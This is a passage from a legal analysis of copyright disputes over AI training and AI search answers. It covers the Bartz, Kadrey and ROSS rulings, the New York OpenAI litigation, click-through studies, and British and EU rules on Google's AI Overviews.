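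Harry Potter is among the most quoted books in the world, so the results would probably be different for an obscure novel. Even so, these results show that the copied text does not always stay hidden. A court would need evidence about the particular model, its safeguards and the book.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within days of each other in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated books and later bought print books in bulk, scanned them and destroyed the paper copies. It kept the files in a central library and chose books from it for training.

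Judge William Alsup treated training, scanning and the pirated library as three different uses. He called training fair use and "exceedingly transformative" in passages of his order quoted in Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025). He compared the models to a reader who hopes to become a writer and studies books to create something different. He found scanning fair because Anthropic had replaced each book it owned with one searchable file, and there was no evidence that it had shared the files outside the company.

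The judge held that the pirated library was not fair use. Anthropic had built a permanent, general-purpose collection without paying for it, and later using some of the books for training did not excuse this. He also doubted that any company could justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought, even if it immediately used the book for training and then deleted it.

Alsup drew on the search rulings in his reasoning about Claude's output. The authors did not claim that Claude had given users infringing text, and Alsup likened the software that screened Claude's answers to Google's limits on snippets. He wrote that the authors would have a different case if infringing text had reached users. He was willing to assume that the models had memorised the books because nobody had shown that the public could read them. The later extraction of a nearly complete novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet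 is the kind of evidence the authors lacked.

Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the claims over pirated books, one of the largest copyright settlements in American history. Bruni records that the court issued an opinion on its preliminary approval in October 2025. Because the case settled, no appeals court would review Alsup's ruling on training.

### Kadrey v. Meta and market dilution

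Thirteen authors sued Meta in *Kadrey v. Meta* for training its Llama models on books from LibGen and similar sites. Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative and also ruled for the developer. But he wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. He said these authors had lost because they made the wrong arguments and failed to gather evidence for the right one.

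Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed about pirated copies. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads in light of their purpose, training Llama, so the transformative purpose of training covered the downloading too. OpenAI says the rulings differ because Anthropic had built a general library and Meta had not. The companies did differ in this way, but Alsup's doubts about piracy applied even to a company that kept no library.

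Judges Alsup and Chhabria disagreed more deeply about whether training a model is like teaching people to write. The plaintiffs in *Bartz* had warned that models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup replied that this was like complaining that schools teach children to write well, since copyright does not protect authors from competition. Chhabria called the analogy inapt. A child who learns to write from books becomes one more writer, whereas a model lets one person produce countless competing works with very little time and little creativity.

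Bruni also objects that a person can read a book without copying it, but a developer has to copy it to train on it, and copyright law regulates copying. The comparison with learning therefore leaves out the act that needs a defence, while the comparison with search at least involves copying on both sides. Bruni's objection doesn't settle whether the copying is fair.

Chhabria examined three kinds of harm to the authors' market. The first was that Llama might reproduce their books, but the authors' experts could extract no more than 50 words from it. The second was the loss of licence fees for training. Both judges rejected this because an author has no right to a fee for a use that is otherwise fair, so it would be circular to treat the missing fee as proof that the use is unfair. The third was market dilution, the idea that a model can flood the market with works that don't copy any sentences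 from the books it was trained on but still take readers away from them.

He thought dilution would often be the decisive argument against developers and could succeed with proper evidence. It would matter most for works that readers treat as interchangeable, such as some kinds of romance or spy novel, and less for famous authors whose readers look for them by name.

The main objection to dilution is that copyright protects expression, not an author's sales in general. OpenAI cites the Google Books ruling, which disregarded sales that authors lost because a snippet had supplied a fact. OpenAI argues that competition from a new novel is no different if the novel copies no protected expression. Copyright law lets a person read every John Grisham thriller and then write a competing one.

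This is a strong argument, but the comparison with snippets is imperfect. A reader who found a date in a snippet took a fact, which no author owns. A model's ability to write a competing novel comes partly from copies of protected novels, and the fourth fair use factor concerns the market effect of that copying. The dispute is over whether the effect counts when it comes from works that don't infringe anyone's copyright. The Google Books judges did not have to decide this because Google's service could not write books.

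Bruni observes that the dilution theory strains copyright's usual distinction between style, which anyone may imitate, and expression. She also identifies a harm that doesn't depend on substitution. Developers may take the value of expressive works without returning anything to the system that pays people to create them, which could eventually leave developers with fewer good human works to train on. This harm is a reason for legislators to consider payment, but it is harder to fit into a test focused on the market for a particular book.

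The evidence on dilution in the New York case is mixed. OpenAI's economist compared sales of more than 100 of the authors' books with sales of books that OpenAI had not used for training, and found no statistically significant difference. However, the plaintiffs include Grisham, Martin and Jodi Picoult, the kind of authors whom Chhabria thought least likely to suffer. If AI-written books depress the sales of all human authors, the comparison will also miss that loss, because books that OpenAI never used will lose sales too. The Authors Guild cites academic studies that found a surge in new titles after ChatGPT's release, and lower sales for human-written books as a category once AI-generated ones reached the top of the market.

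### The Copyright Office on the search precedents

In May 2025, a month before the two rulings, the U.S. Copyright Office addressed many of the same questions in a pre-publication version of *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3*, its report on training. The Office thought training a general model on a large and varied collection would often be transformative. But it rejected the argument that training is a purely analytical use, reasoning that models learn how writers select and arrange words, which is the part of a text that copyright protects.

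The US Copyright Office accepted the search rulings as relevant but applied them selectively. Under the third fair use factor, it considered the copying of entire works less clearly justified for training than for Google Books or thumbnail search. A search tool must copy a page to find phrases in it, whereas a model can learn English without any particular novel. The Office recognised, though, that developers might need to copy whole works to build a capable model. It also adopted the Google Books court's focus on how much text reaches the public, so effective safeguards on a model's output would help a developer's fair use defence.

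The Office also endorsed the dilution theory, while conceding that it was entering "uncharted territory". Its report does not bind the courts, and Alsup rejected the theory a few weeks later.

### The New York litigation

*In re OpenAI*, the combined New York cases before Judge Sidney Stein, is the most direct test of the search precedents. As a trial judge in New York, Stein must follow the Second Circuit's decision in Google Books. He may find the Ninth Circuit's image search rulings, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* persuasive, but he does not have to follow them.

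Google kept exact copies of whole books and deliberately displayed some of the text. Microsoft argues that if this was lawful for building a tool to find books, it must also be lawful to use books to build a tool with a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI makes a similar argument about the market, saying that snippets were meant to show an author's words, while a model is meant to produce new ones. It cites the image-search cases, *Kelly* and *Perfect 10*, to show that displaying part of a work is acceptable if nobody would use the part in place of the whole.

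The Google Books court relied on both the search tool's usefulness and its narrowness, but this reasoning considers only usefulness. Google's tool could offer people little beyond information about a book. A general model has more uses, and some, such as writing a thriller, are much closer to the purpose of the books it was trained on. Wider usefulness can therefore strengthen the argument that the model benefits the public while weakening the argument that it doesn't substitute for those books.

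The defendants also use the search cases to defend the downloads from LibGen. In *Google Books*, the court considered the scans together with the search tool they made possible, rather than asking whether scanning was transformative in itself. OpenAI asks for the same treatment, and notes that Google's thumbnails in *Perfect 10* came partly from websites that had infringed copyright. In *Google Books*, however, Google scanned books that libraries had lent it. The Authors Guild answers that *Warhol* requires a court to examine each use separately, and that OpenAI obtained for free what it would ordinarily have had to buy.

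Each side divides the conduct in the way that helps its case. The defendants want the court to consider downloading and training together, but to leave infringing output for separate claims. The authors want downloading considered alone, but they judge training by the competing books a model can write. Sag reports that the US government filed a statement supporting fair use on 1 September 2026. The government also wants to separate training from output. Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes this position as a rule that training is not infringement unless a distinct use substitutes for protected expression. The Google Books decision gives limited support to such a clean separation, because the court approved the scanning together with a service that revealed very little of the books.

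The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, argues in a brief supporting the plaintiffs that fair use depends on the facts of each case, so earlier decisions cannot determine the result even for a similar technology. It also argues that *Warhol* significantly undermines the decisions on which the defendants rely, and that Google Books and the image-search cases are distinguishable anyway. It counters Google Books with *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), in which the Ninth Circuit held that a home-design website could not justify displaying full photographs merely by making them searchable.

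The services in the search rulings differed from generative models in what they gave the public. Google Books identified the book behind every snippet, whereas a model trained on the book usually does not. In image search, a thumbnail was a poor copy that led people to the photographer's website, but a model's answer can be complete in itself. These differences do not show that the initial copying had a different character, and the defendants' comparison with search is strongest for that copying.

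The news publishers raise a further difference in their opposition of 23 October 2026. They say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to learn general patterns (as summarised in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026). Alsup answered this kind of argument by reasoning that if a developer needs a great many works, using any one of them is about as reasonable as using the next. That justifies copying on a large scale, but gives less reason to copy a particular publisher's work without permission when a developer could license other text.

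Licensing may also distinguish AI training from Google Books, where the existing licences covered only the display of text. Companies now sell licences for training itself, and the Copyright Alliance lists many such deals, though the California judges considered that market irrelevant. OpenAI says that negotiating a licence for each work would cost far more than that work contributes to a model.

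At OpenAI's request, Microsoft gave it portions of the index behind the Bing search engine, and OpenAI tested whether web data could improve its models. The plaintiffs' expert says the portions contained between 8 and 24 of the plaintiffs' works, but Microsoft calls the evidence inconclusive. Microsoft defends the transfer as a step in training, not as part of running a search engine. That is the right basis for judging it, because the law accepts an index for its use in search, and that acceptance does not extend to other uses of the same files.

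On 2 November 2026, Rijo reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were asserting rights in 10.8 million works. Judge Stein had not ruled by that date. Any appeal would go to the Second Circuit, which decided Google Books.

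## ROSS Intelligence: a search engine trained on a rival's headnotes

On 29 September 2026, while the New York cases were awaiting a decision, the Third Circuit became the first US appeals court to rule on whether training an AI system is fair use. The court, which covers Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, a start-up that had used editorial material from the legal database Westlaw to train a competing product. The comparison with search suited ROSS better than any chatbot developer, because its product was a search engine that found passages in court opinions and showed them to lawyers. It never showed anyone the material ROSS had copied. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case".

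### How ROSS built its search engine

Anyone may copy an American judicial opinion. Westlaw, which Thomson Reuters owns, adds headnotes above the text of an opinion. Each headnote briefly states a point of law from the opinion, and a lawyer can click on it to jump to the passage it summarises. Westlaw's editors generally follow the court's language and try to keep each headnote under 800 characters. Westlaw has about 28 million headnotes.

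Three computer science students from the University of Toronto founded ROSS after entering an IBM competition. They wanted lawyers to search by asking questions in plain English instead of using keywords. ROSS had about ten million court opinions to search, but its program first had to learn what makes a passage a good answer. The company hired a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to write about 25,000 training memos. Each memo contained a legal question and four to six passages from opinions, which the writers graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant.

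Suppose the question in a memo was whether a tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken. A passage that answered exactly this question would be graded "great", and one about withholding rent over a leaking roof might be "good". A passage on landlords' duties in general would be "topical", and one about parking fines "irrelevant". ROSS needed the bad answers as well as the good ones, because the program learned by comparing them.

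The memo writers based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes, which gave them "an easy way" to frame a question. The passage labeled "great" was usually the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. ROSS therefore benefited from the judgment of Westlaw's editors in both the wording of the questions and the choice of answers.

ROSS then converted the memos into numerical form and trained its program to recognise which passages answer a question well. The program could apply what it had learned to questions the memos had not covered. It answered a lawyer's question with quotations from judicial opinions and generated no new text.

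Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and ROSS closed the following year, citing the cost of the lawsuit. ROSS's own expert had identified 2,830 headnotes that the memo questions closely resembled, even though the underlying opinions were worded quite differently. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, compared the texts one by one and ruled that no reasonable juror could doubt that the memo writers had copied 2,243 of the headnotes. He left the others for trial, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025).

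### Whether a headnote is original

Copyright protects a text only if its author made at least a few creative choices. ROSS argued that Westlaw's editors made none worth protecting, because their job was to repeat what a court had said. Judge Bibas disagreed and compared an editor to a sculptor, who creates something by "chiseling away the surrounding mass".

The appeals court agreed with him. Editors had to choose which point a headnote would cover, which facts and reasoning to include, and how to state the point briefly and accurately. The court found a minimal "creative spark" in these choices, as quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026). It did not decide whether a headnote that repeats an opinion word for word would qualify, because none of the 2,243 headnotes did that.

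Six legal research platforms had urged the opposite result. Stanford Law School's *Juelsgaard Clinic Urges Court to Protect Innovation in Legal Search* (2025) describes their brief, in which they argued that nobody can own individual headnotes. Critics also rely on the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect a sentence if its idea can be expressed in only a few ways. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) contends that the court got this doctrine wrong.

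The objection has some force for a one-sentence rule of law, which an editor can state accurately in only a limited number of ways. It is weaker for these headnotes, because Judge Bibas selected them for how far their wording departed from the opinions. That difference in wording shows that the same point could be stated in more than one way.

### The same purpose as Westlaw

At the hearing in June 2026, Judge Emil Bove asked why ROSS's use was transformative "as opposed to just a different type of legal search engine". ROSS's lawyer, Mark Davies, first pointed to the memos, which contained much more than headnotes. Bove said he was asking about the finished product and repeated the question several times. According to the Third Circuit's *Transcript from the audio recording of the oral argument* (2026), Davies eventually conceded that for a lawyer looking for a case, "at some level, they're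 the same".

Davies wanted the judges to compare how each company used headnotes. Westlaw displays them to help lawyers navigate an opinion, while ROSS used them to teach a program how legal questions relate to legal answers. Thomson Reuters's lawyer, Dale Cendali, wanted the judges to compare what the two companies sold. She argued that training was only a means of building a second legal research platform. Both descriptions are accurate, so the result depended on which comparison was legally relevant.

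The court chose the second. It accepted that training "arguably" made the use slightly different, but Westlaw used headnotes to help people find relevant law, and ROSS used them to build a platform that did the same. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the court called the use "minimally transformative, at best". Thomson Reuters had also used headnotes to train an AI search feature, which made it harder for ROSS to present training as a new purpose.

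ROSS relied on the Google Books decision, and the court distinguished that case on the same ground. Google's tool helped people find books, which is a different purpose from reading them, and it could lead them to buy a copy. ROSS sent nobody to Westlaw and hoped to replace it. Technically, ROSS was about as close to a conventional search engine as an AI product can be, but courts had accepted search engines partly because they led people to the works they copied.

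ROSS met one condition of acceptance more fully than Google had, because it showed the public none of the headnotes. Judge Bibas had counted this in ROSS's favour under the third factor, the amount taken, which he judged by how much of the copied text reached the public. Cendali objected that visibility mattered in the Google Books case only because people might have read the snippets instead of the books, whereas ROSS could take Westlaw's customers without showing anyone a headnote.

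The appeals court ruled less favorably for ROSS on this factor than Bibas had. ROSS said it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's headnotes, which would be about 22,400. The court instead asked whether ROSS had taken more than it needed, and found that it had, because ROSS could have written its questions from the opinions. The court also treated each headnote as a complete work.

ROSS's argument from software cases also failed because the judicial opinions were available. In several earlier cases, courts had allowed companies to copy a rival's program to study it and make compatible products. Kang (2025), in *Amicus Brief of Abraham Kang in Supp of ROSS*, argued that these cases protect any copying done to reach unprotected material, provided that the final product contains no protected expression. But the software in two of the main cases was in a form that people cannot read, so engineers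 had to copy it to find out how it worked. Bove pointed out that ROSS's staff could read the opinions. Davies agreed that they could have used them, but said that necessity was not strictly required and that the start-up had been under "huge time pressure". The court answered that ease, unlike necessity, "is not a justification for copying."

### Lost customers and lost licences

ROSS won only the second factor, and only slightly, because headnotes are largely factual. On the fourth, market harm, Davies argued that the copyrighted work was the headnote and that nobody buys a headnote. Montgomery-Reeves responded by citing an earlier case about film trailers. Disney did not sell its trailers separately either, but they drew people to its website, and a company that copied them reduced their value.

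The evidence that ROSS competed with Westlaw was strong. ROSS ran advertisements comparing the two services, charged similar prices and persuaded some law firms to switch. Davies replied that some customers had gone back to Westlaw, and that Thomson Reuters had produced no subscriber figures to show a loss. He accepted that ROSS had the burden of proof on harm, which weakened this reply, though he said that only Westlaw had the numbers.

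Bove also saw a gap in Thomson Reuters's case, because the competition seemed to him "a little disconnected" from the copying. If ROSS had written every question from the opinions, it might have built much the same product and won the same customers lawfully. Thomson Reuters's best answer came from Cendali, who asked why Westlaw would keep paying editors if any competitor could train on their work for free. Such copying would weaken the incentive to write headnotes, which would not happen if competitors did the work themselves.

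Thomson Reuters also claimed that ROSS had damaged a potential market for licensing headnotes as training data. In 2023 Judge Bibas had left the fourth factor to a jury, partly because he was unsure whether Thomson Reuters meant to sell such licences. By 2025 he had changed his mind and counted the threat to data licensing against ROSS, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit explains. Cendali argued that other legal AI companies would find the headnotes useful, and that ROSS had shown demand by paying LegalEase for material it couldn't get from Westlaw.

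Davies called this reasoning circular, saying that any owner could defeat any fair use defence by claiming that it would have done the same thing itself. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* had disregarded lost training fees because they too found the argument for counting them circular.

Despite the objection, courts still count some lost licence fees. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the Second Circuit counted lost photocopying fees against an oil company because publishers already had a workable way to collect them. Under that approach, whether a market exists is a question of evidence. The AI Coalition for Data Integrity, which supported Thomson Reuters, argued that there is already an established market for training data, and the Copyright Alliance says the same in the New York litigation.

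The law professor Sag (2026) answers in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that developers made some of these deals to get access to data or avoid a lawsuit, so the deals do not establish a broader market. This is a good reason not to rely on the number of deals. A developer might pay for an orderly feed of news articles even if it could lawfully copy them from the web. It might also pay because it doesn't know how courts will rule. Such a fee is evidence of legal uncertainty and would disappear if courts found training fair.

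The licensing claim was not especially strong on the facts of *ROSS*. By Cendali's account, ROSS could not get the headnotes from Westlaw, so it is hard to identify a fee that Thomson Reuters lost. It lost the exclusive use of its material instead. Brinsa reports that the appeals court decided the fourth factor against ROSS because ROSS was building a substitute in Westlaw's market. That ground avoids the circularity, since a cancelled subscription costs Westlaw money whether or not anyone has to pay for training data.

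### Why the UpCodes ruling did not save ROSS

Davies opened by arguing that the judges should reverse because of a decision their own court had issued two months earlier. In that case UpCodes, which runs a searchable database of building codes, had published the full text of technical standards that some of those codes incorporate. ASTM, a standards organisation, wrote the standards and owns the copyright in them. In April 2026 the Third Circuit held that publishing them was probably fair use.

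UpCodes copied entire works and displayed them to the public, while ROSS displayed nothing it had taken from Westlaw. The important difference was their purpose. UpCodes published the standards to tell people "only what the law is", according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*. A builder who has to comply with a standard needs its exact text. Headnotes are not law, and someone who wants to know what a court decided can read the opinion, which ROSS already had.

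UpCodes also benefited from weak evidence of harm. According to Justia's *U.S. 3rd Circuit Court of Appeals Opinion Summaries*, the trial judge in that case had found the effect on ASTM's market equivocal at best. Davies took this to mean that Thomson Reuters needed concrete figures. Cendali cited the same ruling to argue that the defendant must prove a lack of harm, and she could point to ROSS's advertisements and the firms that had switched. Sterne Kessler had warned after the hearing that the precedent might work against ROSS for this reason.

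### How far the ruling reaches

Some critics think the courts gave too little weight to the fact that ROSS did not show the copied headnotes to its users. Authors Alliance (2025) defended copying as an intermediate step towards extracting facts and ideas. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, criticised Judge Bibas for failing to engage with the rulings on book search and on software that stores student essays to detect plagiarism. The appeals court did address book search, and its approach is compatible with the plagiarism ruling because a service that checks essays does not compete with the students who wrote them.

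A harder problem for the court's approach is that almost any two products have the same purpose if described broadly enough. A chatbot entertains people, as a novel does, and explains things, as a textbook does. In *ROSS* the court did not need a broad description, because the two companies sold the same service to the same customers and ROSS said so in its advertisements. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the ruling does not establish which of them a judge should compare with a particular book.

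The court stressed that it was not deciding a case about generative AI. But Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expected other parties to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Montgomery-Reeves had questioned Davies on this point at the hearing, and he agreed that ROSS could not draft a brief or give advice as ChatGPT can. Cendali told the judges that *Bartz* was consistent with a ruling against ROSS. In that decision, Judge Alsup found the training of Claude transformative but agreed with Bibas that training a competing tool for finding court opinions was not.

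Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, takes the copyright owners' view that the reasoning extends to generative AI. Part of it plainly could, because generative AI developers often argue that training is lawful if the model's output contains no protected text, and ROSS lost even though its output contained none. The harm came from a product that competed with Westlaw without reproducing it, which gives some support to authors who complain about competition from books that a model writes. That support is limited because ROSS used one publisher's work to replace that publisher's service, whereas a novelist's book is one of millions in a model's training data.

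The decision does not bind Judge Stein in New York, but he may find it persuasive, and both Sag and the Copyright Alliance cite it in their briefs to him. Its relevance will vary with the product. A company that trains a model on a news agency's reports and sells news summaries to the agency's subscribers would be in much the same position as ROSS, unlike a company that uses the same reports to train a programming assistant.

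## AI answers compared with search results

ROSS's program showed lawyers passages that judges had written. Most newer AI search tools write their own answers from the pages they find. Google places such answers, called AI Overviews, above many of its ordinary search results and also offers a chatbot-style version called AI Mode. ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search company, answer questions from the web in much the same way. When news publishers objected, OpenAI compared its answers with the snippets in Google Books.

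### From web page to answer

A language model's weights contain no information from after its training, so a model alone can't provide a museum's opening hours for today. Developers address this with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant web pages and gives the model passages from them along with the user's question. Google and its regulators usually call this grounding.

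In its court filings, OpenAI calls ChatGPT's web search feature "Browse". If someone asks "when does MoMA open today", ChatGPT first turns the question into a fuller query (in OpenAI's example, "MoMA NYC opening hours July 23, 2026"). It sends the query to Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which returns links and short snippets, as PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* explains. ChatGPT then selects pages that look relevant, requests their content, and adds excerpts to the prompt, the text from which the model generates its reply. The user sees the reply and links to the sources, but not the excerpts.

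Google can skip the live request, because its crawler has already copied the pages for its search index.

| Step | Search result with a snippet | AI answer |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the page | A crawler copies it in advance | The software uses a copy from the index or fetches the page on request |
| Selecting text | The engine picks a line or two near the search terms | The software picks passages, often from several pages |
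| Using the text | The engine displays the extract | The software inserts the passages in the prompt |
| What the user reads | The publisher's own words, cut short | New text that may paraphrase, combine or copy the passages |
| Link | Each extract belongs to one link | Links accompany the answer |

The first two steps are close to ordinary search, and the important difference comes when the model writes the answer. If a city closes a bridge and three local papers report it, a search snippet might read "The council closed the bridge on Monday after inspectors found", and the reader has to open the article to learn what they found. An AI answer can give the cause, the detour and the reopening date in two sentences, with links to all three papers, so the reader has less reason to open any of them.

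In other ways, retrieval is much more like search than training is. It lets the software cite its sources, and it doesn't change the model's weights. If a site's owner blocks a page today, the software can stop using it in tomorrow's answers, but a page is hard to remove from a trained model.

### How often people click

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, published the best-known study of AI summaries and clicks in July 2025. Pew examined 68,879 Google searches that 900 American adults made in March 2025, using browsing records they had agreed to share. About 18% of the searches produced an AI summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 15% of visits to results pages without a summary, but in only 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a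 page with a summary (26% against 16%).

Google replied that Pew had used a flawed method and an unrepresentative set of searches, and that Google Search still sent websites billions of clicks a day. In August 2025 Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, wrote that total clicks had been fairly stable over the previous year and that more of them were "quality" clicks, in which the person does not quickly return to the results. Google did not publish the data behind these statements.

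Pew's comparison may overstate the effect of AI summaries, because Google shows them more often for long searches and for questions, and people may click less after those searches anyway. Ahrefs, which sells software to website owners, tried to allow for this by comparing how click rates changed between March 2024 and March 2025 for 300,000 search terms, half of which produced AI Overviews. For the terms with AI Overviews, the top-ranked page received 34.5% fewer clicks than the trend for the other terms would have predicted. Ahrefs's customers have an interest in the subject, but its method deals with the problem better than a simple comparison. Pew's 1% figure doesn't depend on comparing different searches.

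Google's claim about total clicks may be true even if publishers benefit little. If people search more often, the total can hold steady while each search sends fewer visitors to websites on average. Reid acknowledged that some sites were losing traffic while others gained it.

OpenAI hired the economist Avi Goldfarb to examine whether people visited the news publishers' sites less after they started using ChatGPT, and he found no effect. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticised his analysis without measuring the effect themselves. His finding is useful evidence about the publishers in the lawsuit, but it can't be extended to Google, whose summaries appear where many readers used to find links to the news.

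### One crawler for search and AI

The court in *Field* relied on the no-archive tag, which let owners keep a page in Google's search results without Google offering a copy of it. Publishers long had no equivalent for AI Overviews.

Google uses one main crawler, Googlebot, for both search and the AI answers within it. A publisher that blocked Googlebot to stay out of AI Overviews would also disappear from Google's search results, as heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google* points out. Google did offer tags that limited or blocked the use of a page's text in AI answers, but the same tags shortened or removed the snippet under the page's ordinary search link, which helps people decide whether to click. Another control, Google-Extended, let publishers keep their pages out of the training of Google's models for use outside search, but it did not keep those pages out of AI Overviews.

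OpenAI gives its automated visitors separate names, so a site can admit one and refuse another. It therefore argues that publishers who did not block Browse gave it an implied licence, as Field had given Google. OpenAI had announced the name Browse uses and explained how to block it, and it says that *The New York Times* knew this but waited nearly a year to block it. In *Meltwater* the court rejected a similar argument, partly because it understood robots.txt as a simple switch that could not distinguish between uses. OpenAI replies that its separate names let sites make that distinction.

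According to PayAuthors, the publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system and that they had objected through their terms of use, by blocking bots and by suing. OpenAI's argument is better than Meltwater's was, but at most it covers copies made before a publisher blocked Browse. It also applies poorly to the copies OpenAI emphasises. By OpenAI's count, over 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were only Bing's search results, which OpenAI received without visiting the publishers' sites. Each result contained just a short snippet, which makes the copying look modest, but a publisher could not have prevented those copies merely by blocking OpenAI from its site.

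Publishers can opt out through robots.txt only if the crawler's operator obeys it. Ziff Davis, a technology news publisher, alleges that OpenAI's GPTBot copied its sites despite instructions to stay out, according to Judge Stein's *Opinion and Order* (2025).

### What Britain and the European Union have done

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone furthest in separating search from AI answers. In October 2025 it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the regulator set rules for the company's conduct. It imposed the first such rule on 3 June 2026. In its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), the CMA found that publishers had too little choice over how Google used their content in AI, too little information about that use, and too little credit for it.

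Google must now let publishers withhold their content from AI answers, in search and in products such as its Gemini assistant, and from the training of its models. It may not lower publishers' ranking in ordinary search results for doing so. It must also credit sources clearly and tell publishers how often its AI features display their content and how often people click. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months to offer the choice page by page, according to a CMA summary, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). The figures will combine AI Overviews and AI Mode, so publishers will not be able to tell which of the two their readers came from.

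The CMA first proposed a control that did not cover fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a particular task. Publishers warned that Google could then fine-tune its search model on pages it was no longer allowed to retrieve, and the CMA extended the control to all training. Opting out still does not remove content that Google has already added to its models. Google told the CMA that removing it was not feasible, PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt-out rights today* reports.

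Some publishers wanted the CMA to make Google use a separate crawler for AI. They argued that this would make Google's compliance easier to check, and a trade association noted that Microsoft and OpenAI already run separate crawlers. Google called the idea an extreme structural remedy. The CMA rejected it because it would cost both websites and Google more than better controls would. Googlebot accounted for about half of all web crawling in May 2025, and a second crawler on that scale would slightly raise costs for a very large number of sites.

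The British rule restores much of the choice that site owners had over cached pages, but it may not give them much bargaining power. If one newspaper withholds its report on the bridge, Google can answer from the other two, and the newspaper that opted out loses even the link. Some respondents to the CMA said publishers might feel they had to appear in AI Overviews because the overviews are so prominent on the page. The CMA has not required Google to pay for content, but it has said it will consider further measures if publishers do not get a fair exchange.

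In December 2025 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether Google had abused its position by using publishers' content for AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying them properly or giving them a way to refuse. The Commission has made allegations but had announced no decision by the end of October 2026. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct* notes that such investigations have no legal deadline. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *Google illegally scraped the web to fix its AI problems* (2025), Google said the case risked stifling innovation in a market that was "more competitive than ever".

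The European Publishers Council (2026) complained in February that Google had changed from a service that refers readers to publishers into an "answer engine" that replaces their journalism. *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Google announced an opt-out in June and that the Commission then asked publishers whether it was useful, with answers due by 28 August. Five French publishers' groups complained in October, with evidence from the launch of AI Overviews in France on 22 July. Google could face a fine of up to 10% of its global annual revenue, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026).

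### The American lawsuits over AI summaries

In the United States, most of the dispute is about copyright. *The Missing Fair Use Argument in the Copyright Battle Over AI Summaries* (Diab, 2026) describes how Condé Nast's parent company and other publishers sued Cohere, which sells AI to businesses, and how Dow Jones, Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster sued Perplexity. The publishers object that the systems copy their pages for retrieval and produce answers that reproduce their text or replace a visit to their sites. They also say the systems sometimes attribute invented statements to them. Two other suits accuse Google of breaking competition law by making AI Overviews a condition of visibility in search.

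The early rulings depended on what the answers contained. In April 2025 Judge Stein examined about a dozen pages of ChatGPT and Copilot summaries of articles from the Center for Investigative Reporting, a non-profit news organisation. He dismissed its claim over the summaries because they presented the facts in a different order, style and length than the articles did. In October he let novelists pursue a similar claim because ChatGPT's summaries of George R. R. Martin's books included the setting, plot and characters, which copyright protects. Sag objects that by this reasoning Wikipedia's plot summaries would infringe too.

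In November 2025 Judge Colleen McMahon allowed the publishers' suit against Cohere to proceed. Many of the answers were nearly identical to the publishers' articles, and one copied eight of the ten paragraphs of a *New Yorker* piece with very minor changes, far more than any search snippet displays. These rulings decided only which claims could go forward, not whether an AI summary is fair use.

OpenAI bases its main fair use argument on the Google Books decision, which gave little weight to sales lost because a snippet supplied a fact. OpenAI argues that Browse likewise supplies facts by extracting them from news articles and restating them, and that it limits how many words from any one source can appear in an answer. The publishers reply that Browse has the same purpose as their articles, to deliver the news to readers.

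The argument from facts is strong when a user asks for a sports score or a museum's opening hours. It is weaker as a general defence of AI answers, because the Google Books judges also relied on Google's limits on snippets, including its decision to show none from dictionaries. Perplexity answers questions that people would look up in a dictionary or an encyclopaedia, and two of the companies suing it publish those works. Perplexity says that its software fetches a page only when a person makes a specific request, and that its excerpts are limited and do not compete with the originals. But Diab notes that Perplexity has also advertised its product as a substitute for visiting the sources.

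The U.S. Copyright Office treats retrieval more sceptically than training. In its May 2025 report, it said that retrieval is less likely to be transformative if the system summarises the pages it finds instead of linking to them.

Diab thinks comparing AI search tools with snippets and news digests is too narrow. Because these tools can also compare sources, explain terms and answer follow-up questions, he prefers to compare them with the video recorder, which the Supreme Court allowed Sony to sell in 1984 because it had substantial lawful uses. He accepts that his argument would be weaker if users often stopped at the first answer. Pew found that people more often stopped browsing after seeing a Google summary, which weakens his argument about AI Overviews, though people may behave differently in a chatbot built for conversation.

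### The Wikimedia Foundation's brief

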